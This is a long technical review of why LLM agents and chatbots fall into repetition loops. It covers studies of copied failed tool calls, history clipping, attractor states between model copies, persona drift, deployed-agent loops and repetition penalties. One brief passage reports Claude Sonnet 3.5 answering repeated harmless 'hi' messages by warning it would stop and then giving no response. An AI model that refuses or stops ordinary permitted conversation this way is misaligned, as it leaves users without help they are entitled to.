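In tests on two models, Gumaan varied how the harness recorded the failure. Neither shortening the error message to a bare category nor adding a hint that named the right argument made a clear difference. But after a call had failed twice, it was typically about 28 times as probable as after one failure, and a third failure roughly doubled that probability. This slowing growth resembles the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured with repeated sentences, even though here an error message followed every copy of the call. When the context instead recorded the failure of a different call, most of the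 effect disappeared.

### Keeping, rewording or deleting the failed call

To study the mistakes a model makes on its own, Gumaan had Qwen2.5-0.5B attempt 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. Under the standard harness, which keeps the failed call and its error message, the agent solved 42 per cent of the tasks. Of its failed actions, 31 per cent exactly repeated an action that had already failed in the same run.

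| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Keeps both and tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaces the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Keeps both and blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
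| Replaces the call and blocks exact repeats | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed step produced by far the most repetition. This restores the context that led to the failure, so greedy decoding makes the same call again until the agent runs out of steps. In a six-step run, if the agent's second call fails and it repeats that call to the end, four of its five failures are repeats, or 80 per cent. The measured rate is therefore close to the highest possible.

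If an agent uses sampling, each retry could turn out differently. Zhanfu Yang, in earlier work that Gumaan cites, recommends clearing a failed attempt before trying again, and that may still be good advice for such an agent.

The negative gains were measured in the probability test, on failed calls that greedy decoding would not have chosen, so recording them introduced a mistake the model would otherwise have avoided. In a real run, the failed call was already the model's top choice. Recording it changed the context, and the agent usually did something else next. For this agent, a standard record of the failure worked far better than no record.

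In rewording, the harness replaces the failed call with a description of what went wrong, for example that attempt 1 at `create_event` failed because an argument was badly formatted. Across the six models, this removed 76 per cent of the effect on the failed call's probability. In the two models where Gumaan tried it, a note saying only that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well. The benefit therefore came from leaving out the call, although the model still needs the diagnosis to work out a better call.

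In the free runs, rewording halved the repeat rate, but 24 tasks are too few to rule out chance. Rewording did not help the agent solve more tasks. The results table shows a fall from ten solved tasks to eight, although one passage of the paper states that success rose.

The blocking method sets the probability of a failed call's last token to zero whenever the model has written the rest of the call. This made repeats rare, but the agent solved no more tasks than before. In one run, the agent kept the failed call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. A more basic problem than repetition was that 18 per cent of the agent's actions were ordinary prose where the harness expected a tool call.

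#### The instruction not to repeat

Telling the model not to repeat failed calls raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14. The repeat rate fell from 31 to 24 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for the change on matched tasks runs from a 44-point fall to a 12-point rise. In the probability test, the instruction barely changed the likelihood of the failed call. Gumaan concludes that the instruction does not remedy repetition. The copied call is still in the context, and a general prohibition does little to counteract its effect.

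Why success rose is unclear, and Gumaan offers no firm explanation. The instruction may have made the model more careful in general, and its runs were shorter, at 47 generated tokens instead of 67. The rise could also be due to chance. Even if no task went worse with the instruction, four tasks that changed at random would all change in the same direction one time in eight.

### Attention to earlier replies

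Wan and colleagues looked for signs of imitation in the models' attention. They found that tokens in a new reply attended more strongly to tokens near the same position in earlier replies. The tenth token, for instance, attended more strongly to tokens near the tenth position. This pattern appears as a diagonal line on a chart of attention between two replies. The team measured it as the attention that falls within five tokens of the matching position.

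Qwen3-8B placed about 9 per cent of its attention on earlier replies, and nearly a quarter of that lay on the diagonal. The share on earlier replies grew with every round, while the share on the user's messages stayed fairly stable. Llama-3.1-8B had less diagonal attention and repeated its last action less often. It did so in 17 per cent of maze steps and 6 per cent of steps in a crafting game, compared with 22 and 28 per cent for Qwen.

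Two models are too few to establish a link. Diagonal attention could also be harmless, because an agent's replies share a format. The token that names the action tends to be in a similar place in each reply, and a model might attend to the earlier ones only to reproduce the format. The measurements also average all the heads in the last layer, so they cannot show whether a few copying heads are responsible. Wan and colleagues say they have not proved that diagonal attention lowers performance.

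### What clipping does

A round is one observation and the model's reply. With a sliding window of six rounds, an agent that has been going round in circles for that long sees nothing but circling. Clipping instead lets the history grow to a limit $H$ and then cuts it to the latest $L$ rounds:

$$C_t=\begin{cases}\text{the latest }L\text{ rounds} & \text{if the history has reached }H\text{ rounds,}\\ C_{t-1}\text{ plus the new round} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

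Wan and colleagues mostly used $H=12$ and $L=1$. With these settings, the history cycles through 1 to 11 rounds and averages 6, the same as a six-round window, so a difference between the two methods can't come from the average length. Clipping is also faster because the harness only adds text to the end between cuts, so the model can reuse its stored keys and values.

The team compared the methods in eight environments, including a simulated shop, household tasks, mazes and puzzles. The models sampled at temperature 0.8, so they could produce different outputs from identical contexts. The table gives average scores out of 100.

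| Model | Full history | Latest 6 rounds | Clipped | Clipped, with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

The paper reports that clipping outperformed a window by 4 per cent across all the models, but Llama gained only 0.6 points. GPT-4o-mini gained 5.1 points, about two thirds of which came from the crafting game, where its score rose from 55.0 to 81.8. Adding summaries of the deleted rounds brought no overall benefit, so the gains from summarising may come mostly from removing text from the context.

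Shortening the history sometimes hurt performance. It can remove information an agent needs, such as which cupboards it has already searched. Clipping Qwen's history every two rounds lowered its average to 62.2, and GPT-4o-mini did better with its full history than with clipping in both the shop and the household tasks.

#### A bad start in a maze

In a more controlled test, Wan and colleagues wrote the agent's first four moves themselves. All runs then continued from the same square with the same goal. The good opening went directly towards that square (left, left, up, up), while the bad one went right, left, right, left. They ran each combination of opening and method 64 times, for up to 60 steps per run.

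After the bad opening, the agent scored 32.8 with clipping and 3.1 with a six-round window. A run scores only if it reaches the goal, so these scores correspond to 21 and 2 successful runs. The window did no better than the full history. With every method, the agent did worse after the bad opening than after the good one.

The written moves dropped out of the window within a few steps, so they can't have influenced the agent directly after that. Probably the model had imitated them by then, and its own moves kept the pattern going. Clipping interrupts this by removing nearly all the copies at once. The agent also sees different squares in the two openings, so some of the difference in results between them could come from information about the maze. That doesn't affect the comparison between clipping and the window, which used the same bad opening.

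Training can also reduce agents' tendency to repeat their own actions. Wan and colleagues had Qwen3-8B choose actions once with a short history and once with a long one, then trained it to prefer the choices it had made with the short history. Its diagonal attention fell by over 10 per cent, and its average score with clipping rose from 68.9 to 72.5. The same training raised Llama's score by only 0.6 points.

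*TIDE* (2026) tested 17 models in five environments and found that several did worse with their history than without it in FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. The current board shows everything the agent needs, so a record of earlier moves adds little.

### The lockbox and false observations

If unchanging feedback keeps an agent in a loop, wrong feedback might sometimes free it. Zenkri and Brock (2026) came across this possibility in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, where OpenAI's o1 worked on a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle whose four moving parts block one another in ways the agent has to discover. o1 chose which part to move, and a robot arm moved it.

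The model solved 8 of 10 trials whether it received photographs, photographs with depth information or an exact description of every part's position. It reached that rate after 11 steps with plain photographs and 15 with the exact description. Yet it misread the results of about 22 per cent of its moves when using the photographs and only 5 per cent when using the description.

To test whether the misreadings helped, Zenkri and Brock gave GPT-4o a simulated lockbox and reported the opposite of a move's true outcome with a set probability. They ran 30 trials at each of seven noise levels. The model succeeded in 7 of 30 trials (23.3 per cent) when the reports were accurate, and in about 20 of 30 (2.85 times the rate) when 40 per cent of them were false. The success rate fell at higher noise levels.

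The researchers counted a loop whenever a series of three or more actions occurred at least twice in a trial. About 80 per cent of trials with accurate reports contained a loop, and the figure was roughly a quarter lower at the best noise level. Loops and success had a correlation of −0.69. Zenkri and Brock suggest that when a part will not move, an accurate report describes the same state as before and gives the model no reason to try something else, while a false report changes the context.

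Because the experimenters set the noise level, the improvement is probably a real effect of the noise, at least for this model and puzzle. The role of loops is much less certain. A successful trial stops early, while a failed one continues, giving the agent more chances to repeat itself. Even an agent that chose among four parts at random would repeat some series of three choices in roughly three quarters of 20-step trials, but in only about a sixth of 10-step trials. Loops can therefore be a result of failure as well as a cause, and either would produce a negative correlation between loops and success. Noise might also help in another way, such as by leading the model to retry a part it had given up on.

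A direct test would prevent repeats while keeping the reports accurate. Gumaan's blocking experiment did something similar with a much smaller model, and it reduced repeats without increasing the number of tasks solved.

### Mistakes that return in later tasks

Some agents save notes from one task and read them in the next, so a mistake can come back after its original context is gone. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle called error reproduction. Suppose the agent in the calendar example saves the rule that the calendar accepts dates in words. The rule leads to more failed calls in later tasks, and the agent saves records of those tasks. When it draws new lessons from the records, it may arrive at the same rule, even if the original has been deleted.

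The team tested three models on benchmarks of household tasks, online shopping and school science. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, then attempted tasks it had not practised. The figures are average success rates over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the agent kept between tasks | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules and summaries it had inferred | 49.0% |
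| Records of past tasks, plus inferred rules | 49.3% |
| Records of past tasks | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary advice written for each task | 59.9% |

On average, every kind of memory was better than none, so the paper's title is an overstatement. But adding stored rules to the records made the agents perform worse. The most successful method, Anti-Persistence, derives advice from the records when a new task requires it and discards the advice afterwards.

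Wang and colleagues also compared discarding the advice with saving it for later tasks. Discarding it worked better in all four cases they tried. The gap was largest for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, where the success rate was 54.7 per cent when the advice was discarded and 26.7 per cent when it was saved. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the difference on the same tasks was only 3.3 percentage points.

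These results show that saved advice can do harm, but not that errors lead to more errors. To test that, Wang and colleagues traced each new rule's ancestors, meaning the rules that were in the context when the agent produced the records the new rule was based on. They flagged a rule if success was at least 5 points lower in tasks that used it. In most settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. However, agents may have used some rules mainly on hard tasks, which would make both the old and the new rule look harmful. The paper does not report the counts behind these rates, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have shown a cause.

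Wrong rules did little damage in their direct test. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 23 per cent without rules, 40 per cent with correct rules and 20 per cent with incorrect ones. It therefore completed about one task fewer with incorrect rules than with none. The test stopped after a single round, so it could not show one wrong rule leading to another.

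### How far the results carry over to larger models

Much of this evidence comes from small models, and copying seems to weaken as models get larger. In the SmolLM2 family, Gumaan's corrective gain rose from −23.9 at 135 million parameters to −18.6 at 360 million and −13.9 at 1.7 billion. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at 38 billion parameters, but that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model is left out at a time. The larger models improved because they copied less, and there was no sign that they made better use of the error message.

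*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found a similar difference in a task where the model repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown rewards. The more often an action appeared in the context, the more certain Gemma2 2B became of choosing it again, even if its rewards were low. Gemma2 27B largely did not show this bias and became less certain as the repetitions increased.

*TIDE* covers the widest range of models. It counts an action as part of a loop if the agent returns to an earlier state and then immediately repeats the same cycle. The table shows the percentage of all actions that are part of a loop.

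| Model | BlocksWorld | FrozenLake | Sudoku | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 51.0 | 63.3 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.8 | 32.0 | 22.5 | 0.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0 | 37.7 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 5.4 | 14.7 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 |

Larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family in most cases. The paper calls this pattern consistent, but in FrozenLake the larger Qwen and Llama models looped more. Reasoning did not always reduce looping either. Phi-4 spent 2.6 per cent of its WebShop actions in loops, while its reasoning version spent 35.7 per cent. By 2025, loops of this kind had almost disappeared in the strongest models. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro spent at most 0.2 per cent of their actions in loops in each of the five environments.

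Large models may still get stuck in ways that TIDE's measure misses. An agent may return to a failed plan after doing something else, or try the same idea in different words. The lockbox study counted returns to a failed plan, which is one reason GPT-4o's loop rate of 80 per cent can't be compared with the near-zero figures for Gemini. Self-conditioning would not count as a loop under either definition if the new mistakes differ from the old ones.

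The finding about deleted failures should hold for models of any size, because it depends on the decoding and not on the model. How much a recorded failure increases a large model's tendency to repeat the failed action still needs to be measured. Gumaan tested models only up to 1.7 billion parameters because the experiments ran on a laptop, but testing a larger one would take little compute, since the probability test needs only a few hundred passes through a model.

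## Observations of long conversations and deployed systems

Experiments on small models can isolate a cause, but much of what people know about repetition in large commercial models comes from observing them. Researchers have let models talk to each other for dozens of turns, and developers have described failures in their products.

### Two copies of a model talking to each other

When two copies of a model talk to each other, the conversation gets no outside input after the opening prompt. The same network generates every message from a transcript it wrote itself. As these conversations grow long, they often settle into an attractor state, a narrow pattern that they rarely leave.

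*System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), Anthropic's report on testing the two models, describes 200 open-ended conversations of 30 turns between copies of Opus 4. In at least 90 per cent of them, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness, a word that came up about 96 times per conversation. They went on to thank each other profusely and write spiritual poetry. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often expressed in emoji, Sanskrit or blank messages. Anthropic calls this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and had not trained the model to produce it.

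Most of these conversations settled into a shared subject and tone without word-for-word repetition, but at least one also seems to have become a loop. The copies used a spiral emoji about 3,000 times across the 200 conversations, and 2,725 of those were in a single conversation.

When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the emoji and silence. Even when automated safety tests gave Opus 4 a task or role, it entered the state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of conversations.

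Later Claude models settled into other patterns. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the spiritual ending occurred in 32 per cent of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Messages between copies of Opus 4.6 shrank to single emoji in 57 per cent of conversations, and those between copies of Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 per cent. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55 per cent of its conversations ended with the copies repeatedly discussing their inability to stop. In some conversations, the copies began with a small task they had invented but abandoned it within a few turns.

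#### Models from other developers

In February 2026, a researcher posted similar experiments with models from OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google and several makers of open models. Each model talked to a copy of itself for 30 turns, starting from five prompts that invited it to discuss anything. GPT-5.2 tended to design systems with rules and version numbers. Grok 4.1 Fast produced strings of invented words, and the Claude models exchanged farewells until they said almost nothing. The open model Trinity Large often repeated passages word for word. A reader compressed the transcripts as a rough measure of duplication. Trinity Large's transcripts shrank to a 57th of their original size, while those of most leading models shrank to about a tenth.

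Instructions had only a limited effect. When the system prompt forbade GPT-5.2's usual pattern, two copies of the model started one conversation normally but had produced a branching decision procedure by turn 22. When the researcher also set climbing as the subject, the copies stayed on it but discussed it like engineers diagnosing a fault.

The researcher suspected that a long, unusual conversation takes a model so far from its chat training that it reverts to its earlier behaviour. The OLMo models were useful for examining this because their developer publishes checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive stages of training. After 1,000 steps of training on example answers, OLMo 3 got stuck on bullet points about safety policy. After 6,000 steps, all five conversations were exact cycles of the same paragraphs. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two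 answers, made the conversations more varied. They were also varied early in reinforcement learning, but by step 2,300 four of the five had become a series of calm, nearly empty messages.

If chat training steadily suppressed an older tendency to loop, the model should have looped less after 6,000 steps than after 1,000. It did not, so the results do not fit a simple return to earlier behaviour, though five conversations per checkpoint is a small sample.

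#### Measuring where conversations end

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side in favour and the other against. A separate network converted each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for similar texts. Ko and Geiping then subtracted each topic's average embedding so that differences between topics would not dominate.

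When copies of one model debated each other, the replies began in a region common to all models and moved towards one typical of that model. The same thing happened when neither side had a position to defend, and repeated runs ended in similar places. To measure how separate the regions were, Ko and Geiping compared each model $A$ with its nearest neighbour $B$:

$$S(A)=\min_{B\neq A}\frac{\text{mean squared distance between final replies of }A\text{ and }B}{\text{mean squared distance of }A\text{'s final replies from their centre}}.$$

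The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the score can never be below 1, because the numerator is $A$'s spread plus $B$'s spread plus the squared distance between their centres, and $A$'s spread alone gives a score of 1. Two models whose replies had exactly the same distribution would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The conversation paths and the repeated runs are better evidence for attractor states than this score.

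Debates between different models show how much the partner matters. On average over 17 pairs, their final replies were 23.6 per cent closer together than when each model debated its own copy. Ko and Geiping measured how far one model moved towards the other as

$$\alpha=\frac{(m-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the points where the models end up with their own copies, and $m$ is where model $A$ ends up with $B$. A value of 0 means no movement towards the partner, and 1 means moving the whole way. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.266. Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more as well. But the models also moved in directions unrelated to their partner, typically by about 0.8 of the distance between $s_A$ and $s_B$, so the result was not a simple blend of two styles.

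Ko and Geiping cite a possible explanation from the writer Scott Alexander, in which each copy slightly amplifies the tendencies in the message it has just read. This would be self-reinforcement of themes instead of exact words. But it does not seem to apply to everything a model expresses. When neither side had to defend a position, the models' opinions settled at stable levels instead of growing steadily more extreme.

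None of these studies varied the amount of repeated text while holding length and new information constant. The closest test was on speech models, where forcing a model to say "purple" made it keep using the word. A similar test could replace some of the copies' messages with unrelated ones of the same length.

### Persona drift and the Assistant Axis

Chat training teaches a model to play the character of a helpful assistant. Persona drift is a gradual move away from that character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in models' activations that tracks this drift.

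They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. For every role, they averaged the model's residual stream over its replies. The axis is the difference between two averages:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}}.$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{assistant}}$ comes from replies the model gave as itself, and $\bar h_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the roles it played. The dot product of $v$ with the model's current activations measures how close the model is to its usual character.

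Pushing the models' activations along this axis, away from the assistant, made them more likely to take on another identity, such as an economist born in São Paulo. Pushing harder made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style. That style resembles the late messages in conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, but the resemblance may be superficial, because Lu and colleagues did not measure the axis in any Claude model.

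In one study of drift, a language model played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, for up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing. They drifted furthest when the user was working through emotional problems or asking about the nature of AI.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on that message, not on its previous position. This is evidence against a drift that simply builds up with every turn. Earlier turns can still matter indirectly, since they influence what the user writes next.

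Lu and colleagues varied the subject of the conversations but not the amount of repetition. A long philosophical conversation contains many similar messages, but its subject alone could account for the drift. So their results do not show that repeated text moves a model along the axis, or that a model far from its usual character is more likely to loop.

The team also tried to prevent drift with activation capping. With $v$ scaled to length 1 and a chosen minimum $\tau$, they replaced an activation $h$ with

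$$h-v\cdot\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\,0).$$

If the minimum is 5 and the activation's position on the axis is 3, capping adds $2v$ to bring the position up to 5. An activation already above the minimum stays the same. Capping activations in several layers cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that used a role to elicit them, without lowering overall performance on four other tests. It also made the model's replies less harmful in a conversation with a simulated user in distress. It is unknown whether capping would bring a conversation out of an attractor state.

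### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, challenge the idea that models keep getting worse as a conversation goes on. At each turn $t$, they compared a model's next-token probabilities $q_t$ with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which had the same conversation and the original goal. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_t=\sum_y q_t(y)\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}.$$

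Here $p_t(y)$ is the probability GPT-4.1 assigns to token $y$. The divergence is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they differ. It measures distance from GPT-4.1's predictions, which may be wrong.

In one experiment, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, such as using exactly three bullet points and an academic tone. New instructions increasingly conflicted with these rules, for example by asking for a personal anecdote. In the other, models played shop or airline customers in the benchmark τ-bench, each with a goal such as exchanging a keyboard. In both experiments, the divergence went up and down but did not keep growing.

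The team then repeated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. OpenAI's o1 rated the replies from 1 to 5, with higher scores for replies that fitted the customer's goal and character. The table shows averages over all turns.

| Model | Divergence | With reminders | Judge's score | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
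| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

The divergence fell by only 6 to 12 per cent, but the judge's scores rose by 16 to 27 per cent. A reminder is also a repetition, so this is another case where an extra copy helps because it restates the goal.

Dongre and colleagues argue that something pulls a drifting model back towards a stable level. They base this on fitting a line to the change from one turn to the next in the rewriting task:

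$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t.$$

A negative $b$ means that high values tend to be followed by a fall, which can happen without a restoring force. If a quantity varies at random around a fixed average, an unusually high value is likely to be followed by a lower one, and $b$ is $-1$. Without reminders, the fitted values were $-0.96$ for GPT-4.1 and $-1.05$ for Llama 3.1 70B, so random variation alone could explain them.

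The line predicts no change at a level of $-a/b$. With reminders, this level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70-billion-parameter model, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

These results are compatible with the evidence for attractor states. The conversations were much shorter than the 30 turns in Anthropic's test, and the models had a task throughout. Divergence would also level off in a conversation that had stopped changing because it was stuck in an attractor state, so levelling off is reassuring only if the amount of divergence is acceptable.

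### Agents and apps in use

A report from a deployed product can show that a failure happens outside the lab. It usually cannot show how often the failure happens, because developers write about striking runs and seldom count the ordinary ones. It also cannot establish the cause unless someone repeats the run and changes only one thing.

#### A successful query, 254 times

*Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Armin Catovic, armincat blog, 2026) describes a data agent at the software company Funnel. The company randomly assigned each new task to either GLM-5.2, an open model, or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM sent the same database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another, and every call succeeded. At GLM's average of 7.8 seconds per model call, 254 calls would take 33 minutes.

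In one of these runs, the agent was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only the first 20 rows of a result, so repeating the query could not produce more. The harness had no safeguard against repeated calls, and the tool descriptions were ambiguous about what the tools returned. Some of the agent's saved instructions also referred to tables and fields that did not exist.

Errors in the context cannot explain this loop, because the calls contained none. The preview plausibly explains the first few repeats, since the agent still lacked the data it needed. By the hundredth, the context also held about a hundred copies of the query, and either the copies or the unchanged result could have kept the agent repeating it. OpenHands treats an agent as stuck after four identical actions and results in a row, and a similar rule would have caught both runs early.

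The model mattered too, because Opus worked around most of the same faults. On average, GLM made 66 per cent more tool calls and took 14 per cent longer per task than Opus, even though Opus needed 18.1 seconds per model call. Funnel assigned the models at random, so these averages compare them more fairly than the two extreme runs do. Catovic saw similar tendencies in Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 27B, but does not report how many tasks any of the models attempted.

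#### Old actions in a long game

In 2025, the independent developer Joel Zhang live-streamed Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the video game Pokémon Blue. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once its context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, although the model could accept more than a million. Google calls the observation anecdotal. The agent still completed the game, in 813 hours on its first run and 406.5 hours on its second.

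Length alone may not explain this behavior. The agent found routes by calling a separate copy of Gemini with its own prompt. That copy often worked with more than 100,000 tokens and found paths of up to 50 moves, and in extreme cases 150. The main agent's context, unlike the copy's, contained a long record of its own actions. But finding a route is also a more clearly defined task than deciding what to do next, so the comparison does not rule out length alone as the cause.

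*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) quotes Google's description of the harness, in which a summary replaced the recorded actions every 100 turns and the summaries stayed in the context. Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini read the same context and criticised the agent's play. Zhang changed the harness during the first run, so it is hard to say how much any one part helped.

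Shortening the history can also make loops more common. In a controlled test of Qwen3-8B in *DeLoop*, the agent looped in 29 per cent of tasks with its full history, 57 per cent with a standard running summary and 65 per cent when the harness cut the history short. Gumaan's agent likewise repeated itself most when the harness deleted its failed calls.

#### Small models on a phone

Repetition can begin much sooner in small models. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) is a developer's account of using two models that run on the phone in an Android word game. Each puzzle required a word and several hints, and the model generated a series of puzzles in one conversation. Qwen3 0.6B began to echo its earlier outputs after about three puzzles, and Gemma 4 E2B, with about 2.6 billion parameters, after five to seven. In extreme cases, the responses were nearly identical whatever the word was.

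Oliveira blames limited memory, typically 4,096 tokens on a phone, which forces older text out of the context. But the trouble began after only three puzzles of about 150 to 200 tokens each, so the window may not have been full, even with prompts and failed attempts. The models could also have been copying, since each finished puzzle added another example in the same format. Rejected answers also stayed in the conversation and may have contributed.

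These observations come from roughly 15 manual sessions, which Oliveira describes as development notes, not controlled measurements. The game at first started a new conversation every three puzzles, and later every five. Each restart removed old outputs and old mistakes and also shortened the context, so even a clear improvement would not have identified the cause. In the final version, the game took its words from a prepared list and the model wrote only three hints, each time in a new conversation.

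### Users who keep sending the same message

Sometimes the repetition comes from the user. Anthropic searched 250,000 conversations between real users and an early version of Opus 4 for replies that expressed distress, and found them in 0.55 per cent. Repeated requests for harmful or graphic content were the most common cause, and when users persisted, the model seemed to move from ordinary refusals to stronger language. These figures cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of the content, or show whether the model experiences anything.

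Using a harmless message helps separate the effect of repetition from the effect of content. In informal tests, Anthropic had a user send only "hi", repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 3.5 warned that it would stop responding and then wrote only "[No response]". Opus 4 offered a fun fact about each number as the message count rose. OpenAI reported in 2026 that a model had produced odd output after hundreds of identical user messages.

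Anthropic studied this behaviour on a larger scale in Mythos Preview. For about seven turns, the model mostly remarked on the pattern. It then filled the conversation with a project, such as a serial story or a newsletter, and made it more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi" of its own.

For most of the conversation, the model gave varied replies even though the context contained dozens of identical user messages. Its own text probably helped, because each chapter of a story gave it something new to continue. Repeated user messages also differ from repeated model answers, which serve as examples of what to write next. When the replies became shorter, they also began to repeat, but the conversation was very long by then, and Anthropic did not test which change came first.

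## Trials of remedies

A trial of a remedy deliberately changes something, so it can also test a possible cause of the failure. If removing repeated content from the context stops the failure, that content probably helped cause it. But many remedies change several things at once, and others suppress the repeated output without changing what produces it, so a remedy's success may reveal little about the cause.

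### Penalties on every repeated token

Software for running open models has long offered a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. Its strength $\theta$ usually lies between 1.1 and 1.3, and it changes a token's score $z$ to

$$z'=\begin{cases}z/\theta & \text{if } z\ge 0,\\ \theta z & \text{if } z<0.\end{cases}$$

Dividing a negative score would raise it, so the rule multiplies negative scores instead.

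Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, points out that this rule's effect depends on where zero lies on the score scale, which is arbitrary because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Suppose a model is writing JSON, a text format for data, and needs a closing quotation mark. The mark scores 20 and the best token not yet used scores 17, so the model prefers the mark by about 20 to 1. With $\theta=1.3$, the penalty lowers the mark's score to 15.4, and greedy decoding picks the wrong token. Subtracting 25 from every score beforehand would leave the original probabilities unchanged, but the penalty would then lower the mark's score only from −5 to −6.5, which is still above the other token's −8.

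The same setting therefore has a different strength on every model. Hollows ran each of five models twice with $\theta=1.3$, once with 5 added to every score and once with 5 subtracted. The two runs should have produced the same text, but 58 to 96 per cent of the tokens differed, mostly because one early difference changed the text that followed.

Repetition penalties harm formatted text most, since it has to reuse its brackets, commas and quotation marks. When Hollows asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for JSON in 200 real-world formats, a penalty of 1.3 cut the share of valid outputs from 97 to 23 per cent. At 1.1, the default in the popular program Ollama, 95.5 per cent were still valid. Applying the penalty to log-probabilities, whose zero point is fixed, brought the valid share at 1.3 back to 97 per cent. But this version suppresses repetition less, and on four of seven models no setting Hollows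 tried suppressed it as well as the original penalty does at 1.15 or above.

### Penalizing only what continues a repeat

Most tokens that occur twice have nothing to do with a loop. DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is a sampling rule that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed in 2024. It penalizes a token only if that token would extend an exact repeat. The software compares the end of the text with every earlier passage. If the last $n$ tokens match an earlier passage, the token that came next in that passage loses

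$$\lambda b^{\,n-a}\quad\text{for } n\ge a.$$

The usual settings are $\lambda=0.8$, $b=1.75$ and $a=2$.

In the text "the gate is shut and the gate is", with one token per word, the last three tokens repeat the first three. "Shut" came next the first time, so the penalty lowers its logit by $0.8\times1.75=1.4$, which multiplies its odds by $e^{-1.4}$, or about a quarter. If "shut" had a probability of 80 per cent and "open" 20, each now has about 50. If the model still writes "shut", four tokens match, and the logit of "and", the next word of the copy, falls by 2.45. Once ten tokens match, the penalty is about 70, which in practice rules out the next token of the copy. An ordinary repetition penalty would also have lowered the logits of "the" and "is" in every later sentence.

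DRY also has "sequence breakers": newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. It never penalizes these, and a match cannot extend across one. In a test with tables and dialogues, DRY without breakers penalized necessary formatting at 28.4 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's steps, compared with 1.2 per cent with breakers.

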